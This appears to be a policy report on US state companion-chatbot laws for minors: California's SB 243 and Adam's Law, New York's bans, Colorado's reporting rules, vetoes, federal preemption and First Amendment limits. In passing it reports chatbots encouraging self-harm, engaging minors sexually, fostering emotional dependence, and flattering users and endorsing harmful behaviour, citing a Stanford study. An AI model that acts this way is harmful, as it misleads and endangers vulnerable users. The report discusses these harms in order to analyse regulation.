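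The timing also makes it difficult to credit the laws for Character.AI's ban. The company announced it about two weeks after Newsom signed SB 243 and a week before New York's law took effect, while the families' suits were still open. The company may have responded to any or all of these. If harm to its young users later fell, New York and California couldn't attribute the drop to their own rules.

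The attorneys general also pointed out that Character.AI's limits were voluntary and incomplete, and that a new owner could reverse them. Any operator in California or New York will have to follow the companion laws, but neither SB 243 nor New York's first law requires operators to keep minors out. Companies' current good behavior is therefore a poor reason to leave a safeguard out of a statute.

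### Committees that study AI before a vote

A state that doesn't want to wait for results can at least study a problem before it legislates. Utah's AI office did this for mental health chatbots, and most states have set up committees on AI.

So far, these committees seem to have been better placed to gather expertise than to assess chatbot rules. *Regulating AI* found that their reports consistently emphasized AI's benefits over its risks and tended to discuss the risks briefly and in general terms. The reports also came too early to include results from the companion laws. The study cites a finding by Parinandi and colleagues that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. The committees may have persuaded legislators to act, or states that already wanted to regulate AI may have been more likely to create one.

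A committee could still be useful in 2027 or 2028, when it could compare operators' reports from several states, which few legislators have time to do themselves.

### Colorado's rules as a way to learn after a vote

Colorado postponed some decisions about what evidence to collect by leaving them to its attorney general. HB 26-1263 requires operators to send him an annual report with their crisis protocols, the number of crisis referrals, and any other metrics he thinks necessary to judge how well the safeguards work. His office must post data from the reports online, and it can change its rules without waiting for a new statute.

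The Colorado Department of Law's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), released in June, asked the public which metrics would show whether safeguards worked and which would mislead. It also asked for empirical research and for other laws the office could build on. The draft rules followed on 11 August.

The Colorado Department of Law (2026) proposed that operators report, among other things:

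- the total number of conversations in the period, beside the number of crisis referrals
- the share of referrals that went to users who actually showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm
- how many users they had first taken for adults and later found to be minors, and the reverse
- how often minors encountered prohibited sexual content, with separate counts for cases the operator found itself and cases others reported
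- how they test their protocols, and the results over time

The office could also demand the underlying records, which operators would have to produce within 30 days. Without this power, it would have to rely on companies' assessments of themselves.

The draft rules also list the factors the office will consider in judging whether an operator has taken reasonable measures against emotional dependence. One is whether the operator has tested its chatbot, in realistic scenarios involving minors, for encouraging secrecy or using "loneliness, abandonment, guilt, or emotional distress" to keep a child talking. This resembles both the attorneys general's letter and Washington's law. Colorado's attorney general also joined the Character.AI notice, so his office may have drawn on the findings of the states' investigation. Of all the provisions in the chatbot laws and rules, this one is perhaps the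 most likely to have come from enforcement work, but it could just as easily have come from Washington's law.

Businesses disliked that the draft rules take effect on 1 January 2027, shortly after the office is due to finish them. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least twelve months to comply, or for duties that start in stages. He reported that the office had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and objected that the promise wouldn't bind the office. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules at the same stage.

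The promise also limits what states can learn from enforcement. If the office pursues only the worst operators, courts won't soon clarify what counts as a reasonable measure for an ordinary operator. But companies may report their failures more honestly if they don't expect a lawsuit over each one.

The August draft has at least one error that would compromise the first year's figures. It requires a report on calendar year 2027 by 1 July 2027, when only half of that year will have passed.

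### Figures that would let states compare

The main number California will collect is a count of referrals, which is almost impossible to interpret on its own. Suppose two operators each report 5,000 referrals in a year, one from 10 million conversations and the other from 100 million. The first refers users in 0.05% of conversations and the second in 0.005%. The second operator may have fewer users in crisis, or it may be missing most of them. Colorado's count of total conversations makes it possible to calculate these rates, but not to tell why they differ.

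Two further numbers would help. Let *a* be the conversations in which a user is at risk and gets a referral, *b* those in which a user gets one without being at risk, and *c* those in which a user is at risk and gets none:

precision = a / (a + b)

recall = a / (a + c)

Precision is the share of referrals that are justified, and recall is the share of conversations with an at-risk user that lead to a referral. If an operator makes 5,000 referrals and 4,000 are justified, its precision is 80%. If at-risk users got no referral in another 6,000 conversations, its recall is 40%.

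Colorado's draft requires operators to report precision, the share of flagged cases that are real. It also asks them to describe how they find and count the cases they miss, but lets them choose the measure. An operator could raise its precision by referring only users who state outright that they want to die, and its report would look better while more people went without help. Recall, the share of real cases that the system catches, is closer to what legislators want to know, although it is harder to measure and raises privacy concerns because someone has to review a sample of conversations that the system didn't flag.

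Incident counts have a similar problem. An operator that looks hard for failures will report more than one that doesn't. Colorado's separate counts of failures reported by outsiders would make it easier to spot an operator that finds no failures while its users report many. SB 1119, as it stood in July, would have required operators and California's attorney general to set up public channels for reporting incidents. It would also have given qualified researchers access to anonymized audit data, though the audits would have stayed confidential. Levy's account of the legislation Newsom signed confirms the risk assessments and independent audits but doesn't mention the reporting channels or researcher access.

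The data these laws now collect range from public referral counts in California to nothing in Nebraska, while Washington and Oregon leave publication to each operator. Colorado tried to reduce the resulting confusion by accepting a reasonably similar report written for another state, with an appendix for anything missing. If other states adopted the same rule, operators would have a reason to prepare one detailed report for all of them, and the figures would be comparable without any state copying another's statute.

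The laws' different starting dates offer another chance to learn. Operators' duties begin on 1 January 2027 in Washington, Oregon and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to Inform Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Rulemaking*, Colorado. They begin six months later in Georgia, Idaho and Iowa. A researcher could compare the two groups:

estimated effect = (change in the early states) − (change in the late states)

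Suppose the share of at-risk teenagers who get a referral rises from 60% to 75% in the early states in the first half of 2027, and from 60% to 65% in the late ones. The late states show what would probably have happened in the early states without the laws, so the estimated effect of the laws is 15 − 5, or 10 percentage points.

This comparison would work only if operators treated users differently by state. If a company improved its crisis protocol everywhere on 1 January, Georgia would show the same rise as Washington, and the estimate would be zero even if the laws caused the whole improvement. The comparison also needs 2026 figures from states whose laws hadn't started yet. Operators may have those figures in their logs, but those states' laws didn't yet require them, and the logs become harder to recover every month.

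## How states revised or rejected the first designs

Policy learning is most likely to be found where a governor vetoes a bill or a legislature rewrites its own law, because they usually have to say what was wrong with it. In the year after SB 243 became law, California replaced much of it and New York added a second, stricter law. The governors of California and Arizona also vetoed chatbot bills, for nearly opposite reasons.

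### California's veto of AB 1064

Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on 13 October 2025, hours after he signed SB 243, according to the Associated Press' *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots*. The bill would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence or of engaging in sexual conversations. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) quotes his reasons. He thought the restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots, and he argued that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely.

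Newsom was predicting how companies would respond, since no state had tried such a rule. The prediction was reasonable. Two weeks later, Character.AI decided to bar minors altogether, even without such a law. Despite the veto, Connecticut adopted a similar foreseeability test the following May.

Before SB 243 took effect, Newsom also promised to work with legislators on a new bill in 2026 that would build on it.

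### SB 300 and the ballot measure

Senator Padilla tried to tighten SB 243 with SB 300, whose text dates from 5 January 2026, four days after SB 243 came into force. SB 243 required operators to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for minors, and SB 300 would have required them to prevent it outright.

To support the change, the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited news reports that Meta's internal rules had allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, that xAI had released sexually explicit companions, and that OpenAI planned to allow erotica for adults. The Meta report had come out in August 2025, while legislators were still working on SB 243. Industry groups objected that nobody had yet been able to observe how the original law worked in practice.

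The Senate passed SB 300 by 38 votes to 0 on 26 January, and by July it was waiting in the Assembly's appropriations committee, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300*. Legislators then chose another bill, SB 1119, which deleted the provision that SB 300 would have strengthened and kept the reasonable-measures standard.

OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the child-safety group that had sponsored AB 1064, proposed a ballot measure that would have let California voters enact chatbot rules directly. It covered age checks, risk assessments, content, privacy, audits and enforcement. A coalition of child-safety and civil society groups criticized both the text and the idea of OpenAI writing its own regulations. Children Now, an advocacy group, complained of "numerous loopholes" and limits on enforcement. OpenAI and Common Sense Media halted the effort, according to the California Assembly Committee on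 Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

SB 1119 and a parallel bill, AB 2023, still built on the measure's framework. The measure may also have made businesses more willing to negotiate. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, but called it "an important step in the right direction" and welcomed the subject's return to the legislature.

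### What Adam's Law changed

SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. The table compares the rules on minors in SB 243 with those in the final text of SB 1119.

| Subject | SB 243 | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying minors | Duties apply if the operator knows the user is a minor | Operator must determine users' ages or protect everyone as a child |
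| Reminder that the chatbot is AI | At least every three hours | "Periodically during extended interactions" |
| Time limits | None | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes them |
| Content | Sexually explicit images and direct sexual suggestions | 14 kinds of output, including romance, excessive flattery and encouraging concealment |
| Imminent risk of suicide | Referral to a crisis service | Also a notice to a linked parent or a direct connection to a crisis line |
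| Risk assessment | None | Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot |
| Enforcement | Private suits for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Penalties of up to $15,000 per child, and private suits for actual damages |

Most of these duties start on 1 July 2027. Operators will mainly use an age signal created by an earlier law, AB 1043. Starting in 2027, parents will be able to set up a child's phone or computer to send apps the child's age bracket without identifying the child. Another of the September laws, AB 1856, expands and revises the age-checking rules. Lecher reported that Newsom signed 13 child-safety bills that day, including SB 867, a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16.

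If a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the statute lets the operator connect the child to a crisis line instead of alerting a parent. The operator must notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. Lecher also wrote that operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, which is a stricter requirement than the statute's.

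Legislators dropped the July version's punitive damages and researchers' access to audit data, and replaced a 12-hour deadline for alerting parents with "as soon as practicable". They also changed the audits from annual to every two years. The first audit is due by 2029 for chatbots already on the market, and companies with under $500 million in revenue are exempt until 2032. The law keeps the channels for outsiders to report incidents to operators and, by 2028, to the attorney general.

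The rules for private lawsuits also changed in the companies' favour. Violations of the duties toward minors no longer carry SB 243's $1,000 minimum in damages, and a claim for emotional harm must involve "serious emotional distress".

#### A six-month gap

SB 1119 deletes SB 243's separate duties toward minors, including the three-hour reminder, and replaces them with duties that begin on 1 July 2027. The bill sets no later date for the deletion, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California laws passed the year before. For the first half of 2027, California will have neither the old reminder nor the old rule on sexual content for minors. SB 243's crisis protocol and its notice for people who might be misled will still apply.

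This looks like a drafting mistake. The trade group TechNet had complained in the summer that operators would have to follow two overlapping sets of rules, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested aligning them. Deleting the old rules removed the overlap, but legislators seem to have overlooked the dates.

#### The evidence for the change

The legislators based their case mostly on deaths. In an April statement from the Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026), Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said that Adam Raine's case was "not an edge case; it is a warning" and that no platform had been held accountable.

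The committee also cited a Stanford study in which AI systems endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. After a single conversation with a flattering AI, participants were less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts. These findings are a good reason to worry about flattery and support the new rule more directly than the suicide cases do, but they can't show whether a legal limit would reduce the harm.

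TechNet had an interest in delay, but it correctly told the committee that there was "no empirical record" on whether SB 243 was working, falling short or having unintended effects.

### New York's second companion law

New York's second law, S9051B, changes the original design more than California's does. The 2025 law, which remains in place, requires operators to remind users that an AI companion isn't human. The new one forbids operators to offer minors a chatbot with any of twelve "unsafe" features.

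Senator Gonzalez and Assembly member Bores sponsored the bill. Gonzalez developed it with Attorney General Letitia James and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. Her committee approved it at its first meeting of the 2026 session. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reported that the Assembly passed it unanimously on 5 June. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, two months after Governor Hochul signed it.

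The twelve features include outputs that suggest the chatbot is human or has a relationship with the user, express its personal opinions, or flatter the user, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. Others involve sexual material, secrecy and self-harm. Operators must offer more than one way to check age, including one that doesn't need a government document, and delete the age data afterwards, LaCasse reports. They can't offer the unsafe features to anyone whose age they haven't checked. According to Levy, the attorney general can sue for damages and to shut down a chatbot. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) adds that the state will run a website for complaints.

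New York also dropped its narrow definition of a companion when it legislated for minors. The 2025 law covers only systems that, among other things, ask unprompted questions about emotions. The new law covers any generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). It exempts customer service and productivity tools only if they can't respond on other topics. The 2025 law probably doesn't cover a general assistant that never raises emotional subjects, but the new law does when a 15-year-old uses it.

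That breadth makes the list of features harder to apply. A homework helper that tells a pupil "I love your opening paragraph" might be expressing an opinion, claiming an emotion and flattering her at once. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined, which leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Common Sense Media's founder, Jim Steyer, called the law the strongest of its kind in the country.

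New York's officials justified the bill by citing harm to children. In a statement, Gonzalez pointed to the January settlements that Character.AI and Google reached with the families who had sued, and said the bill drew on current research about companions and young people. Gioino (2026), in *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*, reported that Hochul spoke of "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped". Neither is known to have cited a result of the 2025 law.

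The attorney general helped write the new bill, and her office, which enforces the 2025 law, may have learned something from complaints or private talks with companies. But that law had been in force for only about three months when the committee approved the new bill, so there can't have been much to learn from.

### Arizona's veto of HB 2311

Arizona's HB 2311, from the same family of bills as Nebraska's law, had similar rules on sexual content, emotional dependence and unpredictable rewards, and would have applied from October 2027. The Senate passed the final version 28 to 0 and the House 35 to 20. Governor Hobbs vetoed it on 19 June 2026.

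According to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2311*, she objected in her veto letter that the bill prohibited families from suing, limited their damages and restricted the state's ability to bring legal action.

The bill's text supports all three objections. Only the attorney general could seek civil penalties, and families couldn't use a violation to support a suit under any other law. An operator's liability was the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, "up to $500,000 per operator". If that cap also applied to actual damages, a few serious cases could have exhausted it. The bill also barred the attorney general from agreeing to a settlement that required anything beyond the listed duties, even if a new kind of harm called for a new safeguard.

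Nebraska's governor had accepted the same penalty cap and ban on private suits two months earlier. Nothing in the summary suggests that Hobbs looked at Nebraska's experience, and Nebraska's law hadn't yet taken effect. Her objections match specific clauses, and the bill had passed the Senate without an opposing vote, which both weigh against party conflict as an explanation. It remains possible, since she vetoed 88 bills that day, many of them Republican, according to News From The States' *Katie Hobbs adds 88 vetoes to her record*.

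Hobbs's veto left Arizona's children without the bill's limits on sexual and romantic content, which Nebraska's children will have. She evidently preferred no law to one that made those limits hard to enforce.

### Ideas that travelled back

The best-documented example of ideas returning to a pioneer state went from California to New York and back. Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064 in California and helped write New York's bill. In July 2026 two Californian groups told the Assembly committee they would support SB 1119 if it borrowed from New York's bill, which they said built on AB 1064. The committee suggested aligning the two bills to prohibit simulated intimacy, affection or friendship.

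SB 1119 then changed in that direction. The June version barred a chatbot from claiming to be sentient, conscious or human. The final law also bars claims to be "capable of emotion", expressions of romantic interest, claims of a special relationship with the child and encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. New York's text probably influenced these additions, but Bauer-Kahan co-wrote SB 1119 and could have restored her own ideas from AB 1064, which she had written earlier. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, credits AB 1064 for the rules on harmful outputs and doesn't mention New York.

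Washington's influence is harder to establish. Its March law bars chatbots from discouraging breaks or soliciting gifts to keep up a relationship with a minor, and by June SB 1119 had rules on both. The rule on gifts is unusual enough to suggest a connection. But the Assembly committee didn't mention Washington and traced the bill's framework to the ballot measure, which Washington's legislators might also have borrowed from. Instead of adopting Washington's hourly reminders, California limited sessions to an hour, which is a much stronger intervention.

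New York is even less likely to have borrowed from Washington. Its bans on flattery and secrecy resemble Washington's, but its bill was in committee before Washington's governor signed that state's bill, and Common Sense Media (2026) said in June that it had worked on the New York bill for more than a year.

### Known weaknesses or political pressure

The 2026 laws fixed two weaknesses in the first laws that were obvious before those laws took effect. California did not require operators to find out which users were children, and New York had no special rules for minors. Critics were already calling California's law, SB 243, too weak in September 2025.

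Pressure on legislators also grew, mostly because earlier deaths became public. The four suicides on the Assembly committee's list happened between November 2023 and July 2025, before Newsom signed SB 243. Lawsuits over two of them, in Georgia and Texas, were announced in November 2025. Legislators in 2026 were therefore reacting to new information about deaths that the first laws had come too late to prevent, so the deaths weren't evidence that those laws had failed.

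Elections added to the pressure in New York, where Hochul was running for another term on a promise to rein in technology companies and Bores was running for Congress. Industry opposition weakened in California, where OpenAI supported the final bill. Parsons (2026) explained in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children's Online Safety Bills Into Law* that companies that pay for safeguards generally want their competitors to bear the same costs.

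Pressure explains why the bills passed so easily, but it explains their contents less well. A legislature that only wanted to look tough wouldn't have removed minimum damages or exempted smaller companies from audits. Those changes look like the result of bargaining. Hobbs, too, could have signed a popular child-safety bill and taken credit for it.

The two explanations are compatible. Lawsuits and elections seem to have given legislators the votes to fix problems they already knew about. This was a reasonable way to repair gaps visible in the text, but it is harder to defend for the one-hour session limit. The limit's value depends on whether children log off or move to another app, and legislators had no evidence about which they would do.

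California adopted its three-hour reminder without evidence that it would work, and later dropped it without evidence that it had failed. Ten other states still have the three-hour interval in their laws.

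## Federal pressure and constitutional limits on state chatbot laws

Congress could replace any state chatbot rule, such as the three-hour reminder, with a national one. It hasn't so far, but the federal government can influence what states copy even without a new law. It can threaten to sue a state or withhold grants, and it can tell state legislators which subjects it will leave alone. President Trump did all of this in an executive order of 11 December 2025.

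### What the order threatened

The executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws. A president can't cancel a state statute by order, so the task force has to persuade a court that a law interferes unconstitutionally with interstate commerce, conflicts with federal regulations or is unlawful for some other reason.

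The order also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States with listed laws would lose some of their remaining federal broadband money. Other agencies had to consider giving discretionary grants only to states that had no conflicting AI law or agreed not to enforce one while the grant lasted.

The order asked White House advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but spare child safety protections. The order's parts on lawsuits and money contain no such exemption. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story in Newsday, reports that the White House said it wouldn't target state laws that protect consumers and children, so legislators had to rely on that promise. New York's 2025 law and Rhode Island's fit a child safety exemption poorly in any case, because they have no special rules for minors.

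The Justice Department has used the order's approach against one state. In April 2026 it joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI for the time being, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The department argues, among other things, that the law permits unequal treatment by exempting systems that increase diversity, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. That objection does not apply to the chatbot laws.

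In June, the Associated Press still saw no sign that the administration had sued a state or withheld money under the order. The administration had joined a private company's suit, however, so the AP's account is correct only if that doesn't count as suing a state.

### Whether the order steered states toward chatbots

If the order pushed legislators toward chatbots and away from other AI subjects, chatbot bills should have increased while other AI bills declined. The first half of this prediction came true. Two states had companion chatbot laws before the order, and ten more passed them in the next eight months.

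Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that states had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. In May, Colorado passed new rules for companies that use AI in areas such as employment, and Illinois legislators almost unanimously approved a safety bill for developers of the largest models. States had retreated from some of their broadest AI proposals, but the Associated Press attributes this to governors who thought the bills were too hard on the industry. California's governor vetoed one of those bills in September 2024, more than a year before the federal order.

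Chatbot bills also had other causes. The Raine family had sued and California had passed SB 243 before Trump signed the order. Washington's bill became public 20 days after the order, but its drafters had probably started before it was signed.

A better test would check whether chatbot bills' share of all AI bills rose most between 2025 and 2026 in the states with the most broadband money at risk. The available data don't allow this because they include chatbot bill counts only for 2026.

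The order may have mattered more in Republican states. Both companion chatbot laws passed in 2025 came from Democratic states, whereas Brennen counted eight Republican states among the fourteen that passed such laws in the first half of 2026. A Republican legislator who wanted to regulate AI without defying the president had good reason to choose child safety. But child safety is popular with both parties, and Google was supporting bills in several of these states, so the party figures don't isolate the order's effect.

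### Proposals to override state laws

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the bar wouldn't apply to laws on how people use or deploy models. Most chatbot rules should fall outside the bar because they apply to whoever offers the product.

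Some rules are harder to classify. Connecticut forbids offering minors a companion chatbot that is foreseeably capable of certain harms, and a company could argue that meeting this standard requires training its model differently. AI safety groups similarly warned that the bar would be wider in practice than on paper.

The White House was meanwhile negotiating a broader deal with senators. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) describes the terms as a three-year block on state AI regulation in return for three online safety measures: the Kids Online Safety Act, a law against unauthorized AI replicas of people, and federal age verification. Senator Marsha Blackburn led the drafting. If her draft followed the December order, it would spare child safety laws but might still override notice requirements for adults.

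By September another group of senators, led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, was discussing a bill on catastrophic risks that would also override state AI laws. They hadn't published a text, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), so nobody outside the talks could tell whether the bill would affect chatbots.

On 29 June, however, the House passed the KIDS Act, a package of children's online safety bills, by 267 votes to 117 (Bernard, 2026, *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*). An earlier version had cleared committee on party lines in March. The compromise that passed sets a national minimum, lets states go further and leaves out any ban on state AI laws, according to Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval*.

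Senators still distrusted the package. Maria Cantwell said its preemption language would have stopped landmark social media cases in California. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee, replied that the language was meant to let states pass stronger laws (Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026)). The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, defended the language as "appropriately narrow" (Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms*).

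### What the federal chatbot bills borrowed

| Bill | Main chatbot rules | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE BOTs Act, part of the KIDS Act | Notice to minors, crisis hotline, policies on sexual exploitation, drugs and gambling | Passed the House, June 2026 |
| GUARD Act | No AI companions for minors, notices for all users, criminal penalties | Cleared a Senate committee, April 2026 |
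| Kim–Husted bill | Parental safeguards, no romance with children or encouragement of self-harm | Introduced in the Senate, July 2026 |

The SAFE BOTs Act is the clearest case of federal borrowing from the states. Its March version required a notice that the chatbot is AI and advice to take a break after three hours, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026). California's SB 243 has the same notice, advice and interval for minors. The federal drafters changed the knowledge standard, however. SB 243 requires actual knowledge that a user is a minor, while the federal duties also apply when a provider "should have known", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026).

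Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act is closer to the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, though its ban on companions for minors doesn't depend on whether a product is foreseeably harmful. It would also make chatbots tell users of every age that they are not human and have no professional credentials (The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*). The first disclosure resembles New York's notice, and the second reflects the concern behind the therapy laws. But the senators could have reached these ideas without looking to the states, from the cases of children who had died or harmed themselves. Parents of such children watched the committee vote (Office of Senator Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

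Senator Jon Husted, who also sponsors the CHAT Act, introduced the third bill with Senator Andy Kim (News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026)). The bill's limits on romance resemble Oregon's and Nebraska's, but addressing the same subject is only weak evidence of borrowing.

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. In August a Senate committee advanced four child safety proposals of its own, at least one of them on chatbots. Law360 expected them to clash with the House package (*Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). By mid-November senators were looking to use the annual defence bill to pass online safety measures. The one measure they had attached concerns lawsuits by victims of child sexual exploitation, according to Mollenkamp (2026) in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety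 legislation*. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in January will have to start again.

### When a notice or a limit survives the First Amendment

The First Amendment restricts government orders to speak as well as orders to be silent. Courts are more lenient when an order requires a business to state a plain fact about its own product. Since *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about lawyers' advertisements, the Supreme Court has allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures that are reasonably related to preventing deception and aren't unduly burdensome.

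A notice that a chatbot is AI has a good chance of passing that test because it is short and the operator knows it is true. Its weakest point is the link to preventing deception, which is harder to show when a law requires the notice every hour on a product that everyone knows is software.

Warnings about harm are legally riskier. In November 2025 Judge William Martínez blocked a Colorado law that made social media companies tell minors about the health effects of using their platforms (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025)). NetChoice, the trade group that won that ruling, has since sued over similar labels in California and New York, arguing that a state can't use websites as its mouthpieces (Foster's *NetChoice Sues New York* (2026)). SB 243 requires a warning that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. The Future of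 Privacy Forum found no such warning in Oregon's or Washington's law. An operator could dispute that its chatbot may be unsuitable for some minors, but not that it is a machine.

Limits on output raise a harder problem because courts have not settled whether a chatbot's words are protected speech. In May 2025 the judge in the Setzer case, Anne Conway, declined at an early stage to treat Character.AI's output as speech. The case settled before an appeals court could review her decision. Companies can argue that they shape what their models produce much as social media platforms select what users see, and the Supreme Court recognized that selection as expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Users also have an interest in receiving lawful speech, as AEI's *Another Parental Consent Statute, Another Injunction* argues about social media.

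If the First Amendment protects chatbot output, a state that bans particular content usually has to show that the ban serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Protecting children is a compelling interest, so most of the argument would be about how narrowly the legislature wrote the ban. In a ruling published by FindLaw, a federal court in Texas considering an app law acknowledged reports of suicides after chatbot conversations but still required the state to use means that comply with the First Amendment.

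No court seems to have ruled on a companion chatbot law yet. The table compares the main provisions with the closest rulings on other technology.

| Chatbot provision | Closest ruling | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | Factual disclosures in advertising, allowed | Good |
| Warning that it may not suit minors | Colorado's health warnings, blocked | Doubtful |
| No sexual content for minors | Age checks on adult sites, allowed | Good if narrowly drafted |
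| Limits on manipulative design | Arkansas's ban on harmful features, blocked | Depends on the wording |
| Daily time limits for minors | Virginia's limit on social media, blocked | Doubtful |
| Age checks for general use | Blocked in Georgia, upheld in Ohio | Courts disagree |

The Virginia case poses the greatest legal risk to California's limits on chatbot sessions. In February 2026, a federal judge blocked a Virginia law that set daily time limits on minors' use of social media (DLA Piper's *Virginia's Social Media Time‑Limit Law for Minors Blocked* (2026)). Newsom signed California's limits seven months later. Parents can change California's limits, but both laws put a similar burden on teenagers who want to keep talking.

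The Arkansas law barred platforms from using features they knew could have harmful effects, and the judge found that it prohibited too much protected speech (Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025)). In April 2026, a court found that part of a second Arkansas law was probably too vague (Axios' *Court temporarily blocks state's social media law* (2026)). Washington's ban on "excessive praise" and New York's ban on chatbots giving minors personal opinions are open to the same objection.

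In the closest ruling on AI output, a judge on 4 September refused xAI's request to block a Minnesota ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images, mostly because the company had waited three months to sue. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that the judge did not discuss whether the ban was constitutional. xAI has appealed.

Timing could therefore decide some chatbot cases too. Washington's governor signed the state's chatbot law in March, so a company that sues just before the law takes effect in January would have waited much longer than xAI did. But in *NetChoice, LLC v. Skrmetti* (2026), the Sixth Circuit held that companies don't have to wait for enforcement, because compliance costs they can't recover and speech they hold back can both count as irreparable harm.

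That appeals court also upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors' use of social media. In *Netchoice stories*, Masnick and Gellis attribute that decision to moral panic. None of the twelve states with companion chatbot laws is in that court's circuit. Five of them, California, Hawaii, Idaho, Oregon and Washington, are in the Ninth Circuit, so one appeal there could settle a question for all five.

### Drafting with a lawsuit in mind

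The California and Washington laws have severability clauses, which are meant to keep the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part. Oregon's law has no such clause. Courts can sometimes separate a statute's parts without one, but including one makes the legislature's wishes clear.

Legal risk may also explain why the early laws avoided age checks. By June 2025, when California was writing SB 243, judges had blocked age verification for social media in eight states, most recently Georgia (Amy, 2025). But trade groups also dislike age checks, so fear of lawsuits may not have been the only reason.

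Georgia's chatbot law stays close to what courts have allowed. It requires age estimation only in proportion to the risk of sexually explicit content. The Supreme Court had approved age checks for sexual material the day after Georgia's social media law lost in court. California and New York went further in 2026, but both tried to limit how much personal information an age check reveals.

Hawaii offers the best evidence that states learn, because on the attorney general's advice about free speech, its Senate committees deleted their list of statements chatbots would be banned from making to minors. This learning was limited to what a court might accept, which legislators could judge from years of rulings on social media laws. They had no results from chatbot laws to show what would help children.

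### One national rule or many state rules

The case for a single rule rests mainly on the cost to operators of treating users differently from state to state. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for a technology think tank, warns that a patchwork of state laws will complicate compliance and still fail to protect children. The burden would be greatest for small companies because they have fewer lawyers. The December order makes the same argument for start-ups but does not estimate the cost.

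A uniform rule would save that money whether or not it was good. Ambrose also opposes age verification and blanket bans, and the GUARD Act would ban companion chatbots for minors nationwide.

Opponents of preemption argue that Congress would freeze the law too early. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the Obernolte–Trahan draft would turn the current floor for state AI laws into a "federal ceiling". A broad override would be especially badly timed for chatbots, because if it passed before mid-2027 it could end the duties that would produce the first referral reports and make a comparison between states possible. This argument would be stronger if legislators had shown more interest in such data so far, but they couldn't use it at all if the reports were never produced.

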